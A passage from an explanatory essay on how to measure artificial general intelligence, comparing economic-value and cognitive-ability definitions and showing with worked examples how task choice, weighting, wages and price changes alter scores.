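# Measuring general intelligence by economic value or by cognitive ability, and the problem of choosing tasks fairly

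## What is being measured, and what is a task battery?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad ability at or above the human level. Definitions differ on what counts as broad and what counts as ability. Some people measure progress towards AGI by the paid work a system could do. Others test a system's reasoning, memory, learning and other mental abilities, much as psychologists test people. Either way, somebody has to choose the tasks and decide how much each one counts, and those choices can change the result.

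In September 2026, two of the best-known people in the industry declared that AGI had arrived, without saying how they had reached that conclusion. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

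Huang and Brockman could both have used existing definitions of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Huang had already used two other definitions. Fox Business, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, recalled Nvidia's criterion of top-tier scores on professional certifications and standardised tests in a range of fields. In March 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, the podcaster Lex Fridman offered Huang a different criterion, whether an AI could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. Huang replied that AGI was already here. His September post mentioned neither of these very different criteria. Brockman was even vaguer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model,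 Astra or the next one would "cross most people's AGI threshold". That guess is about people's opinions, so a survey could check it but testing the model could not.

The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's 1950 paper. The tests vary widely. To pass Turing's imitation game, a machine must converse like a human being. To pass the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, it must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The AI critic Gary Marcus and the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

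Astra's scores were just as mixed. It scored 97.6% on the mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, 72.6% on the computer-use tasks of OSWorld 2.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, and either 62.7% or 99.9% on the unfamiliar game worlds of ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model. Nobody had tested it directly on some of the other proposed dimensions. The society also had to distinguish Astra from another OpenAI model. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question in mathematics, but said that a stronger internal model had generated the proposed proof and that Astra had formalised and checked it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny. The society also stated that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI."

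Other observers judged anyway. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that there would surely be "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". George Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years ago with the first large language models. Walsh and Agüera y Arcas could accept all of Astra's scores and still disagree, because Walsh is looking for easy tasks that the system fails, while Agüera y Arcas is impressed that there is no fixed limit to the range of tasks people can give it.

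### Definitions by measurement, and what they leave out

An operational definition defines a thing by how to measure it. The physicist Percy Bridgman made the idea famous in 1927, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) describes his favourite example, length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the Moon by timing light on its way there and back. Bridgman held that these were strictly two concepts, and that physicists could use one word for both only because the two methods give the same numbers wherever both apply.

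By that standard, the exam criterion and the billion-dollar company criterion define two different things, and "AGI" can safely refer to both only if the same systems tend to meet both. Helen Toner, a writer on AI, argued in 2026 that the differences between definitions used to look harmless, because machines were far from meeting any of them and might have met them all at about the same time. The differences look less harmless now that AI abilities are "highly jagged", strong on some tasks and weak on others, because a system can satisfy one definition long before it satisfies another.

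A second difficulty is that a test cannot be wrong if it defines what it measures. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what an intelligence test measures, which Lancaster University gives as an example of a problematic operational definition. The philosopher Donald Gillies pointed out that if the method is the whole meaning of the word, then the method is valid by convention, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is a good one. Anyone who defines AGI as passing a certain test can correctly announce AGI when a system passes, but the announcement adds no information beyond the test result.

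Most people who argue about AGI mean something more than a test score. Psychologists call the property that a tester wants to measure a construct, as distinct from the score. The behaviourist Edward Tolman measured hunger in rats as the time since their last feeding. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, observed that a theorist who thinks of hunger as a need of the body's tissues will not accept this measure as equivalent, because it ignores how much energy the animal has burned. In this example, the time is the score and the need is the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the construct. Cronbach and Meehl held that investigators must look for such evidence whenever no criterion or set of tasks fully defines the quality they want to measure. General intelligence in machines has no such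 criterion or set of tasks.

Their own example is about intelligence. A tester starts with a rough idea of intellect and tries seven subtests: vocabulary, arithmetic, general information, similarities, reaction time, bisecting lines, and telling two nearby touches on the skin apart. Scores on the first four rise and fall together, while the other three vary independently, so the tester drops those three and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then somebody adds a block puzzle, explained in mime, and its scores correlate with the first four. The tester has to revise the definition, because "skill with words" cannot be right. A tester's view of the construct therefore depends on which tests are in the battery, since the mistake would have remained if nobody had tried the blocks.

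Cronbach and Meehl thought measurement could start before everyone agreed on a definition. People first judged temperature by touch. They came to trust the thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch, and later trusted it over touch because its readings were much more regular. Early intelligence tests were likewise first checked against schoolteachers' judgements and later trusted over them. So the lack of an accepted test for AGI in 2026 doesn't prove that there will never be one. But the people who use a construct need to share a theory of it. If one researcher means open assault by "aggressiveness" and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that persuades the second that a test works will persuade the first that it doesn't. In much of the quarrel over Astra, people likewise draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they mean different things by "general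 intelligence".

AI researchers have borrowed the vocabulary more readily than the practice. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. About 78% of the articles defined what they were testing, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

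Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to check whether two benchmarks for the same ability, such as reasoning, rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Often there was no difference. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with the reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. Some of the overlap among capability tests may come from the choice of models, which ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, since a huge model tends to beat a tiny one at nearly everything. Still, a tester who gives 20% of a score to "reasoning" and 20% to "knowledge" cannot assume they are separate abilities.

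### How a battery becomes a score

A task battery is the set of tasks on which a tester scores a person or system. It represents the task universe, which is the full range of tasks the tester wants to draw conclusions about. Cronbach and Meehl's method was to define the universe first and then sample from it systematically. Benchmark builders follow this method unevenly. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 55.2% of benchmarks relied at least partly on targeted sampling, in which the builders define a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and many took at least some of their items from whatever data was available. The reviewers give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bars calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a battery of AIME problems is a poor sample of mathematics with numbers of any size.

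Most overall scores then have the same form. The tester multiplies performance on each task by the weight of that task and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the performance on task i, on a common scale such as 0 to 100, and wᵢ is its weight, or how much the task counts toward the total score. The weights are nonnegative and sum to 1. A task that the tester leaves out effectively has a weight of zero.

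Economic-value measures and cognitive measures can both take this form. For an economic-value measure, the task universe is work that people pay for, and the weights may follow wages or spending. For a cognitive measure, the task universe is a range of mental abilities, regardless of their market value, and the weights follow some view of how much each ability matters. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes a cognitive measure whose ten domains come from a theory of human mental abilities. A score of 100% means a match with a well-educated adult.

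They also need different evidence. Cronbach and Meehl noted that when a test is a sample of real work, the behaviour in it may be an end in itself. A law firm can care how well a system drafts contracts without having a theory of intelligence, whereas hardly anyone cares about spatial puzzles except for what they indicate about something else. The economic-value measure is therefore easier to justify until somebody calls the result "general intelligence". That is a claim about a construct, and it needs the same support as any other such claim.

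An invented example with three tasks shows how much the weights can do.

| | System A | System B | Equal weights | Weights favouring legal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal drafting | 90 | 60 | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| Spatial puzzles | 40 | 70 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| Learning a new game | 30 | 60 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| Total for A | | | 53 | 79 |
| Total for B | | | 63 | 61 |

With equal weights, B wins by ten points. If clients pay far more for legal drafting than for the other two tasks, and the tester weights each task by what clients pay, A wins by eighteen, although neither system has changed. A leads by 30 points on drafting and trails by 30 on each of the other tasks, so its overall lead is 30 × (w₁ − w₂ − w₃), where w₁ is the weight of drafting. Because the weights sum to 1, that equals 30 × (2w₁ − 1). A wins exactly when drafting has more than half the total weight, however the tester divides the rest.

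The same reversal can happen when every task has equal weight, because choosing tasks is a less visible way of choosing weights. Suppose the tester replaces the one drafting task with three (contracts, court briefs and letters to clients), and each system does as well on all three as it did on the original. The battery now has five tasks, each worth a fifth of the score, and A wins by 68 to 62.

If A had beaten B on all three original tasks, no weighting of those tasks could have put B ahead, though adding a new task might have. Weights decide the ranking when each system is better at some of the tasks, as we should expect with jagged systems.

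### Ability, breadth and economic effect

People who argue about AGI often fail to distinguish how able a system is, how broad its abilities are, and how much it changes the economy. Musser shows that level of ability and generality are separate dimensions by comparing a pocket calculator, which is far better than any human at arithmetic but useless for anything else, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* makes the same distinction with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which was strong but narrow, and the early language model GPT-2, which was weak but perhaps general.

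A weighted average doesn't distinguish how well a system performs from how broadly. A system that scores 100 on half the tasks and 0 on the other half gets 50, and so does a system that scores 50 on everything. To measure breadth, a tester has to set a passing score for each task and count the tasks on which the system reaches it. Researchers at Google DeepMind did roughly this in 2023, with a scale on which "competent" AGI matches the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks. But, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* pointed out, they did not specify which tasks belong in the battery, or how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one.

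Economic effect is different again, because it depends on what people do with a system as well as on what the system can do. Eva Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, asked the economist Basil Halperin where AGI would show up, and he said in real interest rates, the return on lending after inflation. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real rates, so 10% growth would mean real rates near 10%. Rates had climbed three to four points since 2021, and Halperin attributed some of that to spending by the big computing companies, but Astra added little. He also cited work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi showing that when a major model comes out, the yield on long-term US government bonds typically drops by over 0.1 percentage points and stays lower for weeks.

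Those figures are evidence of what investors expect, but only weak evidence of ability. Halperin's separate reason for thinking that AI still falls short of a well-educated adult was that a model had needed three hours of supervision to move some playlists from iTunes to Spotify. The model was GPT-5.6, so the anecdote doesn't bear directly on Astra. A large economic effect also doesn't require breadth. Holden Karnofsky's term "transformative AI" covers any AI that could cause change on the scale of the industrial revolution, and Todd notes that a system could qualify by being superb at scientific research even if it couldn't do most other jobs. Toner adds that some of the people who have thought hardest about this believe AI could transform the world without producing startling economic statistics.

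## What does it mean to define intelligence by economic value?

Economic definitions of intelligence usually concern the work a system could do, whether or not anyone has given it that work. Mark Gubrud offered one in 1997, when he wrote about machines that would be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, presents this as an early definition of AGI in its briefing *AGI*.

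In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which machines have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, so a tester could report partial progress, such as 10% or 40%, long before any machine reached 100%.

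Nilsson argued that real human-level AI would be able to do most of the tasks people perform for pay. But machines that can do most of those tasks aren't necessarily human-level AI, because a thousand separate programs, each built for one job, might do them even if none could learn a second job. Nilsson wanted researchers to build general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, not a separate program for each. The fraction of jobs that machines can do is the same with either approach, so a tester who wants to detect general intelligence also has to check that a single system can do all of those jobs.

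### The exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In October 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether economics could supply a better measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky had defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", the ability to bring about outcomes that a system prefers, in many different areas, with limited resources. He measured optimisation in bits, based on how rare it is for a possible outcome to be at least as good as the one the system achieved. Each bit halves the share of outcomes that are this good, so a share of one in 1,024 (2¹⁰) means 10 bits of optimisation. To account for efficiency, Yudkowsky suggested dividing by the resources used.

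Hanson replied that Yudkowsky should think in terms of a production function, which is a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. A bakery's production function might give loaves per day from flour, ovens and bakers' hours. For an AI system that translates documents, it could be

y = f(c, m, d)

where y is the number of pages the system translates well, c is computing time, m is memory and d is training data. An economist would then look at partial derivatives. The partial derivative ∂y/∂c is the rate at which output rises with computing time when memory and data stay the same.

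An invented example shows why Hanson objected to measuring intelligence as output divided by resources. Suppose a system writes 10√c pages when given c units of computing time. With 4 units it writes 20 pages, or 5 per unit. With 100 units it writes 100 pages, or 1 per unit. Its measured intelligence would fall by four-fifths, even though its production function stayed the same.

Hanson also saw that his proposal would be hard to carry out. Someone has to merge many different tasks into a few groups, do the same for the inputs, and then decide which inputs or features count as the system's intelligence. Using a production function therefore still requires choosing and weighting tasks, just as building a task battery does.

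Yudkowsky replied at length on 29 October in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, which set out his requirements for a definition and the problems he expected an economic one to have. He wanted a definition to be quantitative and to describe what intelligence does without requiring a machine to resemble a person. An engineer building an aeroplane needs to know how much lift it has and how much more it needs, not only whether it flies.

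IQ tests give numbers, but Yudkowsky rejected them because they are too specific to humans. He imagined the Wright brothers designing their aircraft with a "Fly-Q" test, standardised on the average pigeon and including measures of wingspan and aerial manoeuvres. Such a test might rank pigeons well, but it would be a poor guide to building an aeroplane, which can fly without doing the things that distinguish one pigeon from another. The comparison is a good reason not to assume that a human test works on machines, though it doesn't show that every human test fails on them.

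Yudkowsky's next requirement, which is harder to meet, is that an observer should be able to recognise intelligence without assuming in advance what the system is trying to do. Otherwise the observer can make anything look clever by choosing the goal afterwards. For example, a lottery draw produces one set of numbers out of millions of possible sets, so it would look like a great achievement if the observer decided afterwards that those numbers were the goal. To address this, Yudkowsky proposed treating simple goals as more probable than complicated ones.

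He also wanted to compare systems with different goals. Decision theorists describe a goal with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent prefers it. But these numbers have no natural scale. Multiplying them all by 5 and adding 3 leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, so it makes no sense to call one agent smarter because it achieved 50 units of utility and another achieved 10.

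Market prices put very different things on one scale, but Yudkowsky objects in his post that using them "palms off the problem of valuation on hedge funds". Somebody still has to work out what things are worth, and the prices will be wrong if investors are foolish. An observer also can't use prices to measure how intelligent a whole economy is, because the economy sets them itself, and a more capable one might value the same resources very differently. In an earlier comment, Yudkowsky asked how anyone would value inputs and outputs if an AI replaced money with something else.

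The objection is strongest for new kinds of output. A pharmaceutical company can look up the price of a chemical, but to price a new drug design it has to predict whether the drug will work, which requires some of the intelligence the tester hoped to measure. The objection is weaker for routine work. A business that buys hundreds of translations a year knows roughly what a good one is worth to it, and a tester can use that judgement without a theory of translation. But today's prices reflect how scarce the work is now, and they can fall once machines do it.

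Production functions also work best with fungible (interchangeable) goods. A second tonne of steel is worth about as much as the first, but a second copy of a file adds almost no value. If a tester counts pages, a system that prints the same essay a thousand times will score far higher than one that writes a single new essay, even though both produce roughly the same number of ideas.

Yudkowsky accepted much of Hanson's criticism of division. He noted that a mind achieving 40 bits with a trillion computing operations has the same ratio as one achieving 80 bits with two trillion, though the second is probably better designed. On his own measure, outcomes as good as the second mind's are about a trillion times rarer than outcomes as good as the first's. But he added that a partial derivative also involves division, since it compares a little extra output with a little extra input. He thought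 he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one system ranks above another if it does better with the same resources.

Such an ordering can leave systems unranked. For example, the translation system that produces 10√c pages from c units of computing time does better than one that produces 2c pages when c is below 25, and worse when c is above 25. At 25 units, both produce 50 pages. Neither system is better overall, so a tester who wants a single winner has to choose a computing budget, and the winner depends on that choice.

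Yudkowsky's alternative also had a large weakness. He admitted that nobody can calculate optimisation power exactly for a real-world problem. A reader called Toby then asked about two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, every digit must match its neighbours. In the second, the digits must form a music file that sounds good. Only two sequences solve the first task, all ones and all zeros, so it counts as 9,999,999 bits. Far more sequences solve the second, so it counts as fewer bits, although writing a song seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately see a short program that solves it, and that it would be harder for someone guessing blindly. This is a reasonable defence of the arithmetic, but it means the number of bits doesn't match what most people mean by difficulty.

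Economists can estimate how much more people with high IQ scores earn, and the post ended by considering whether those estimates could be used to put a price on machine intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that the data cover only variation among humans, and asked, "how much would you pay a chimpanzee to run your hedge fund?" An employer can use wage data to estimate what a slightly better analyst is worth, but not what a much less or much more capable mind would be worth. Wage differences also don't reflect the value of abilities that nearly all workers share. Almost every applicant for an office job can follow a conversation and recognise a chair, so these abilities explain little of the difference in pay between applicants, even though an employee without them would be of little use.

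As Yudkowsky understood it, Hanson answered by asking what use a general concept of intelligence has in economics. Yudkowsky replied on 30 October in a post called "Intelligence in Economics". An economist can describe how a factory turns steel and rubber into cars while taking the design for granted. But the design ultimately came from human brains, which shared human genes build to a common plan. Economists can usually leave that plan out of their equations because every firm hires from the same species. They couldn't if some of the designers were machines with very different abilities.

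One reader wasn't persuaded, and asked what this account would let an economist predict that ordinary economics could not. But the same reader thought a theory for building AI could do without such predictions, which seems right. Hanson's tools describe how a known kind of worker produces a known kind of output, while Yudkowsky wanted to recognise an unknown kind of mind. They soon moved on to debating whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, and the debate was later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). By then Yudkowsky was using economic terms himself. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identified the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, roughly how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent.

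### The Charter and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's Charter, first published in April 2018, avoided these theoretical problems by defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition does not depend on a theory of what a system wants, because employers and customers decide what counts as good work. Nilsson's test required only acceptable performance, but it measured progress towards all economically valuable work rather than most of it.

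The wording of the definition mattered more once money depended on it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the agreement through OpenAI's public statements. In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The companies therefore needed a way to tell when that had happened, and "most economically valuable work" was too vague for that.

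The Information reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before on a financial test for AGI. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled.

This test is much more precise than the Charter's definition, but it is a poor measure of intelligence. The $100 billion figure came from what OpenAI owed its investors, and different terms would have produced a different figure. Profit also depends on competition. A narrow system with no rivals could earn $100 billion, while a very general one might earn little if several companies sold equally good systems and drove the price down to the cost of running them. The reported wording also concerned the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI and Microsoft could still have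 disagreed about whether a system would earn that much.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. A panel could stop either company from judging a question in which it had a large financial interest, but the experts would still have needed to agree on what counts as AGI. Yudkowsky had complained that relying on market prices leaves valuation to hedge funds, and the contract similarly left the verdict on AGI to the panel. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

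The arrangement lasted two more months. On 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 and would no longer be exclusive. Willison and The Verge both took this as the end of the AGI clause. The companies had replaced a judgement about intelligence with dates and a sum of money, which both could check. Greg Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" that September, but the published terms did not depend on whether AGI had arrived.

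### What "most economically valuable work" leaves open

The Charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, and the choice can determine whether a system meets the definition. For example, in a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, everyone works the same hours and the system does some of the work better than people do.

| Job | Workers | Annual pay | Total wages | Share of hours the system can do |
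|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care worker | 50 | $30,000 | $1.5 million | 20% |
| Clerk | 30 | $40,000 | $1.2 million | 100% |
| Engineer | 20 | $150,000 | $3.0 million | 90% |

If a tester counts hours, the system can do 58% of the work. If the tester counts only jobs that the system can do from start to finish, it can replace only the clerks, who make up 30% of workers. Weighting each hour by pay raises the first figure to 74%, or $4.2 million out of $5.7 million, while weighting whole jobs by pay lowers the second to 21%. The system therefore counts as AGI when the tester measures hours, because it can do most of the work, but is far from AGI when the tester measures whole jobs.

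Counting hours favors the system, because it assumes that people could split each job neatly between the system and a human. But an engineer may need to understand the 90% that the system does to do the other 10% well. If we count whole jobs instead, a system that does 90% of an engineer's work gets no credit for it. It isn't obvious that OpenAI meant either measure.

Whether to count physical work matters just as much. Suppose all the care work the system can't do is physical, such as lifting and washing patients, and the tester excludes physical work. Then 60% of the hours remain, and the system can do 58 of those 60 points, or 97%. The Charter doesn't exclude physical work, but METR's definition does. It requires AGI to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including complex projects that last months. This excludes nursing and plumbing, but it is stricter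 than the Charter about how much of the remaining work a system must do.

The Charter also doesn't mention cost. A system that writes better contracts than a lawyer but costs ten times as much would outperform the lawyer, but few clients would use it. Nor does the Charter set a threshold for "highly autonomous". If a task takes a person eight hours, and a system can do it with three hours of human supervision, one tester might count five hours of work as automated and another might count none. Testers also have to decide whether a system must beat the average worker in each job or the best, and whether to count unpaid work such as raising one's own children. OpenAI had to settle many of these questions when it later built GDPval, a benchmark with tasks drawn from real occupations.

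Surveys of AI researchers give some idea of how much wording can matter. Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others when every occupation would be fully automatable by the same standard. They told both groups to consider what would be feasible and ignore how quickly employers would adopt it. The table gives the year by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% chance.

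| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The answers are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should come first, because people do many tasks that belong to no occupation. Yet respondents put it decades later in all three surveys. Between 2022 and 2023, a year of rapid progress, the forecast date for tasks became 13 years earlier. In the 2023 survey, asking about occupations instead of tasks made the date later by more than five times as much.

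One possible reason is that "task" makes people think of short, self-contained problems, while "occupation" reminds them of everything a surgeon or a shop assistant has to handle in a year. The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered several particular ones and named one that they expected to be among the last automated. The forecasts are now old, and the Charter's definition requires "most" work while the surveys covered all of it, so these dates aren't predictions of when a system will meet that definition. But the gap is a reason not to treat tasks and jobs as interchangeable.

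### The case for an economic definition

Despite these gaps, the economic definition has the advantage that much of the evidence is public. Anyone can look up which occupations exist, how many people work in them and what they earn, so a company can't quietly invent a list of jobs on which its own system does well. It can still choose a reading of "most" that favors its system, but others can redo the calculation with a different reading.

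Performance at paid work is also hard to inflate by training on puzzles. A developer can train a system on thousands of problems like those in a reasoning test, which may raise its score much more than its usefulness. But an employer will soon notice if a system with excellent exam results can't deal with an angry customer or a missing file. This advantage depends on testing real work or something close to it, and is lost if the tester replaces the job with a set of short exercises.

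The definition also meets some of Yudkowsky's requirements better than his objections might suggest. Clients mostly care about the result, so a machine can do the work in a way no human would. They often accept creative shortcuts, which Yudkowsky wanted a definition to allow and a chess test would forbid. The tester doesn't have to guess the system's goals, because the client has already decided what the work is for.

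Above all, the definition concerns what people have reason to care about, whatever they think of the word "intelligence". If one system could do most paid work better than people, then workers, employers and governments would need to know, even if it failed at some puzzle that children find easy.

The employment test is still parochial in one respect, because its list of jobs comes from a human economy. People pay for work that humans can do, or nearly do, at a price somebody can afford. Yudkowsky wanted a measure that would give a very high score to something that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy, but nobody has that job. A system that could build one and do every existing job would get the same 100% on the employment test as a system that could only do the existing jobs.

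## Does market value track ability when prices change?

Economic-value measures weight tasks by price, usually wages. Yudkowsky objected that this leaves valuation to hedge funds, but even if every investor were wise, prices still wouldn't measure difficulty.

An hourly wage depends partly on skill, but also on how many other people offer the same skill, how much customers want the result, whether the law requires a licence, and how well the workers can bargain. If a state halved the number of licences it gives to electricians, their pay would go up. Wiring would then count for more in a score weighted by wages, although wiring a house would be no harder than before. Reciting ten thousand digits of pi is a much rarer skill than wiring a house, but almost nobody will pay for it. *Measuring the value of women's contribution to the Canadian economy* (2023) reports that caregiving in Canada pays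 less than repairs and maintenance, which men mostly do. This difference in pay does not show that calming a confused patient takes less ability than fixing a tap.

Wages are an even worse guide to what is difficult for a machine. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Human walking, dexterity and vision improved over millions of years of evolution, so nearly everyone has them and nobody can charge much for them.

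Adam Smith observed in 1776 that water is extremely useful but buys almost nothing, while a diamond has little use but buys a great deal. Economists explained this in the 1870s by distinguishing marginal value, which is what one more unit is worth to a buyer, from total value. Price reflects marginal value, while usefulness is about total value. Suppose a household would pay $1,000 for its first bucket of water each day, $100 for the second, $10 for the third, $2 for the fourth, and $1 for a fifth to pour on the flowers. If water costs $1 a bucket, the household buys all five, spending $5 on water that is worth $1,113 to it. If it also buys a diamond for $500 that is worth exactly $500 to it, it spends a hundred times as much as it did on the water and gets less than half the value.

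A score weighted by spending would therefore give the diamond a hundred times the weight of the water. Arithmetic is now rather like water, because few businesses could survive without it but hardly anyone would pay for one more calculation. The economist Benjamin Jones (2026) estimates in *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* that a person needs about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, while a smartphone can do 500 billion of these multiplications in that minute for about a five-thousandth of the cost of the person's time.

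### When a machine makes the work cheap

*On the "economic definition" of AGI* (Togelius, 2024) argues that if a technology outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, that work will become less valuable, and people will mostly stop doing it and find something else to do. A thousand years ago, few people could have imagined that most of their descendants would not farm, or that many would be management consultants and rheumatologists. Togelius, an AI researcher, also imagines taking a language model back to the distant past, with a computer and a big battery. It couldn't milk cows or harvest wheat, and an economy in which most people have to do those things can support only a few advisers. The same system would therefore have much less economic value then than it has now.

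The effect can be large. Suppose customers spend $100 on bookkeeping, care and design, of which $50 goes to bookkeeping. A system can do the bookkeeping but not the other two. Automation then cuts the price of bookkeeping by 90%, and customers buy twice as much of it, so they now spend $50 × 0.1 × 2 = $10 on it. They spend some of the savings on care and design.

| | Spending before | Spending after |
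|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | $50 | $10 |
| Care | $30 | $45 |
| Design | $20 | $25 |
| Total | $100 | $80 |
| System's score | 50% | 12.5% |

The system can do everything it could do before, and it now does twice as much bookkeeping, but its score has fallen by three-quarters. If customers spent the remaining $20 on a new service the system couldn't provide, the score would fall to 10%.

Togelius thinks it absurd to expect a machine to beat people at the new jobs people invent in response to it. History supports this, but past machines could each do only a narrow range of things. A farm worker who lost a job to a combine harvester could learn to keep accounts, which the harvester couldn't. A system that learned new jobs as quickly as people do could take on the new work too, and its score would stay high even if prices changed. The objection is therefore strongest against scores for systems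 that can do only some jobs.

### Old prices or new prices?

Economists faced this problem long before AI, when they tried to measure the cost of living. A simple price index compares what the same basket of goods costs at two dates. *Basic Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2020) describes two natural choices of basket. A Laspeyres index (1871) uses the quantities people bought at the first date, and a Paasche index (1874) uses the quantities they bought at the second. Similarly, a comparison of quantities of work can value the work at the old prices (Laspeyres) or the new ones (Paasche).

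In the example, suppose that each kind of work costs $1 per unit at first and that the prices of care and design don't change. Customers first buy 50, 30 and 20 units, then 100, 45 and 25. The table shows bookkeeping's share of all the work for each combination of quantities and prices.

| | Old prices | New prices |
|---|---|---|
| Old quantities | 50 of 100 = 50% | 5 of 55 = 9% |
| New quantities | 100 of 170 = 59% | 10 of 80 = 12.5% |

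The change in quantities raises the system's share at either set of prices, so the whole fall in its score comes from the change in prices. A tester who keeps the old prices would correctly report that the system does more of the economy's work than before, and one who uses the new prices would also be correct to report that it does much less.

The choice of prices also affects how much the economy seems to have grown. Total work grew by 70% at the old prices, from 100 to 170, but by 45% at the new ones, from 55 to 80. In 1995, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) described the same pattern in its own GDP figures, where weights from a single base year overstated growth in later years and understated it in earlier ones. Later growth is overstated because people buy more of whatever has become cheaper, and the old prices exaggerate what the extra purchases are worth.

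### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming and manufacturing, often end up with a smaller share of the economy, while services that improve slowly take a larger one. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Care homes, for example, have to pay enough to keep staff from leaving for other jobs, so as wages rise elsewhere, an hour of care becomes more expensive even if carers work no faster. In the bookkeeping example, the $45 spent on care could therefore buy the same 30 units as before, at one and a half times the price.

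By Benjamin Jones's figures, farmers get about 10 cents for a pound of maize kernels, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. Because combine harvesters are so good at their part of the work, most of the money goes to later processing, transport and shops, where people still do many of the tasks. Similarly, Americans spend several times as much on restaurant meals as on computers.

Whether a falling price raises or lowers a system's score depends on how readily customers switch to the cheaper work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of bookkeeping falls by 1% relative to other work, the quantity of bookkeeping rises by about σ% relative to other work. Spending is price times quantity, so

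new spending ratio = old spending ratio × (relative price)^(1 − σ)

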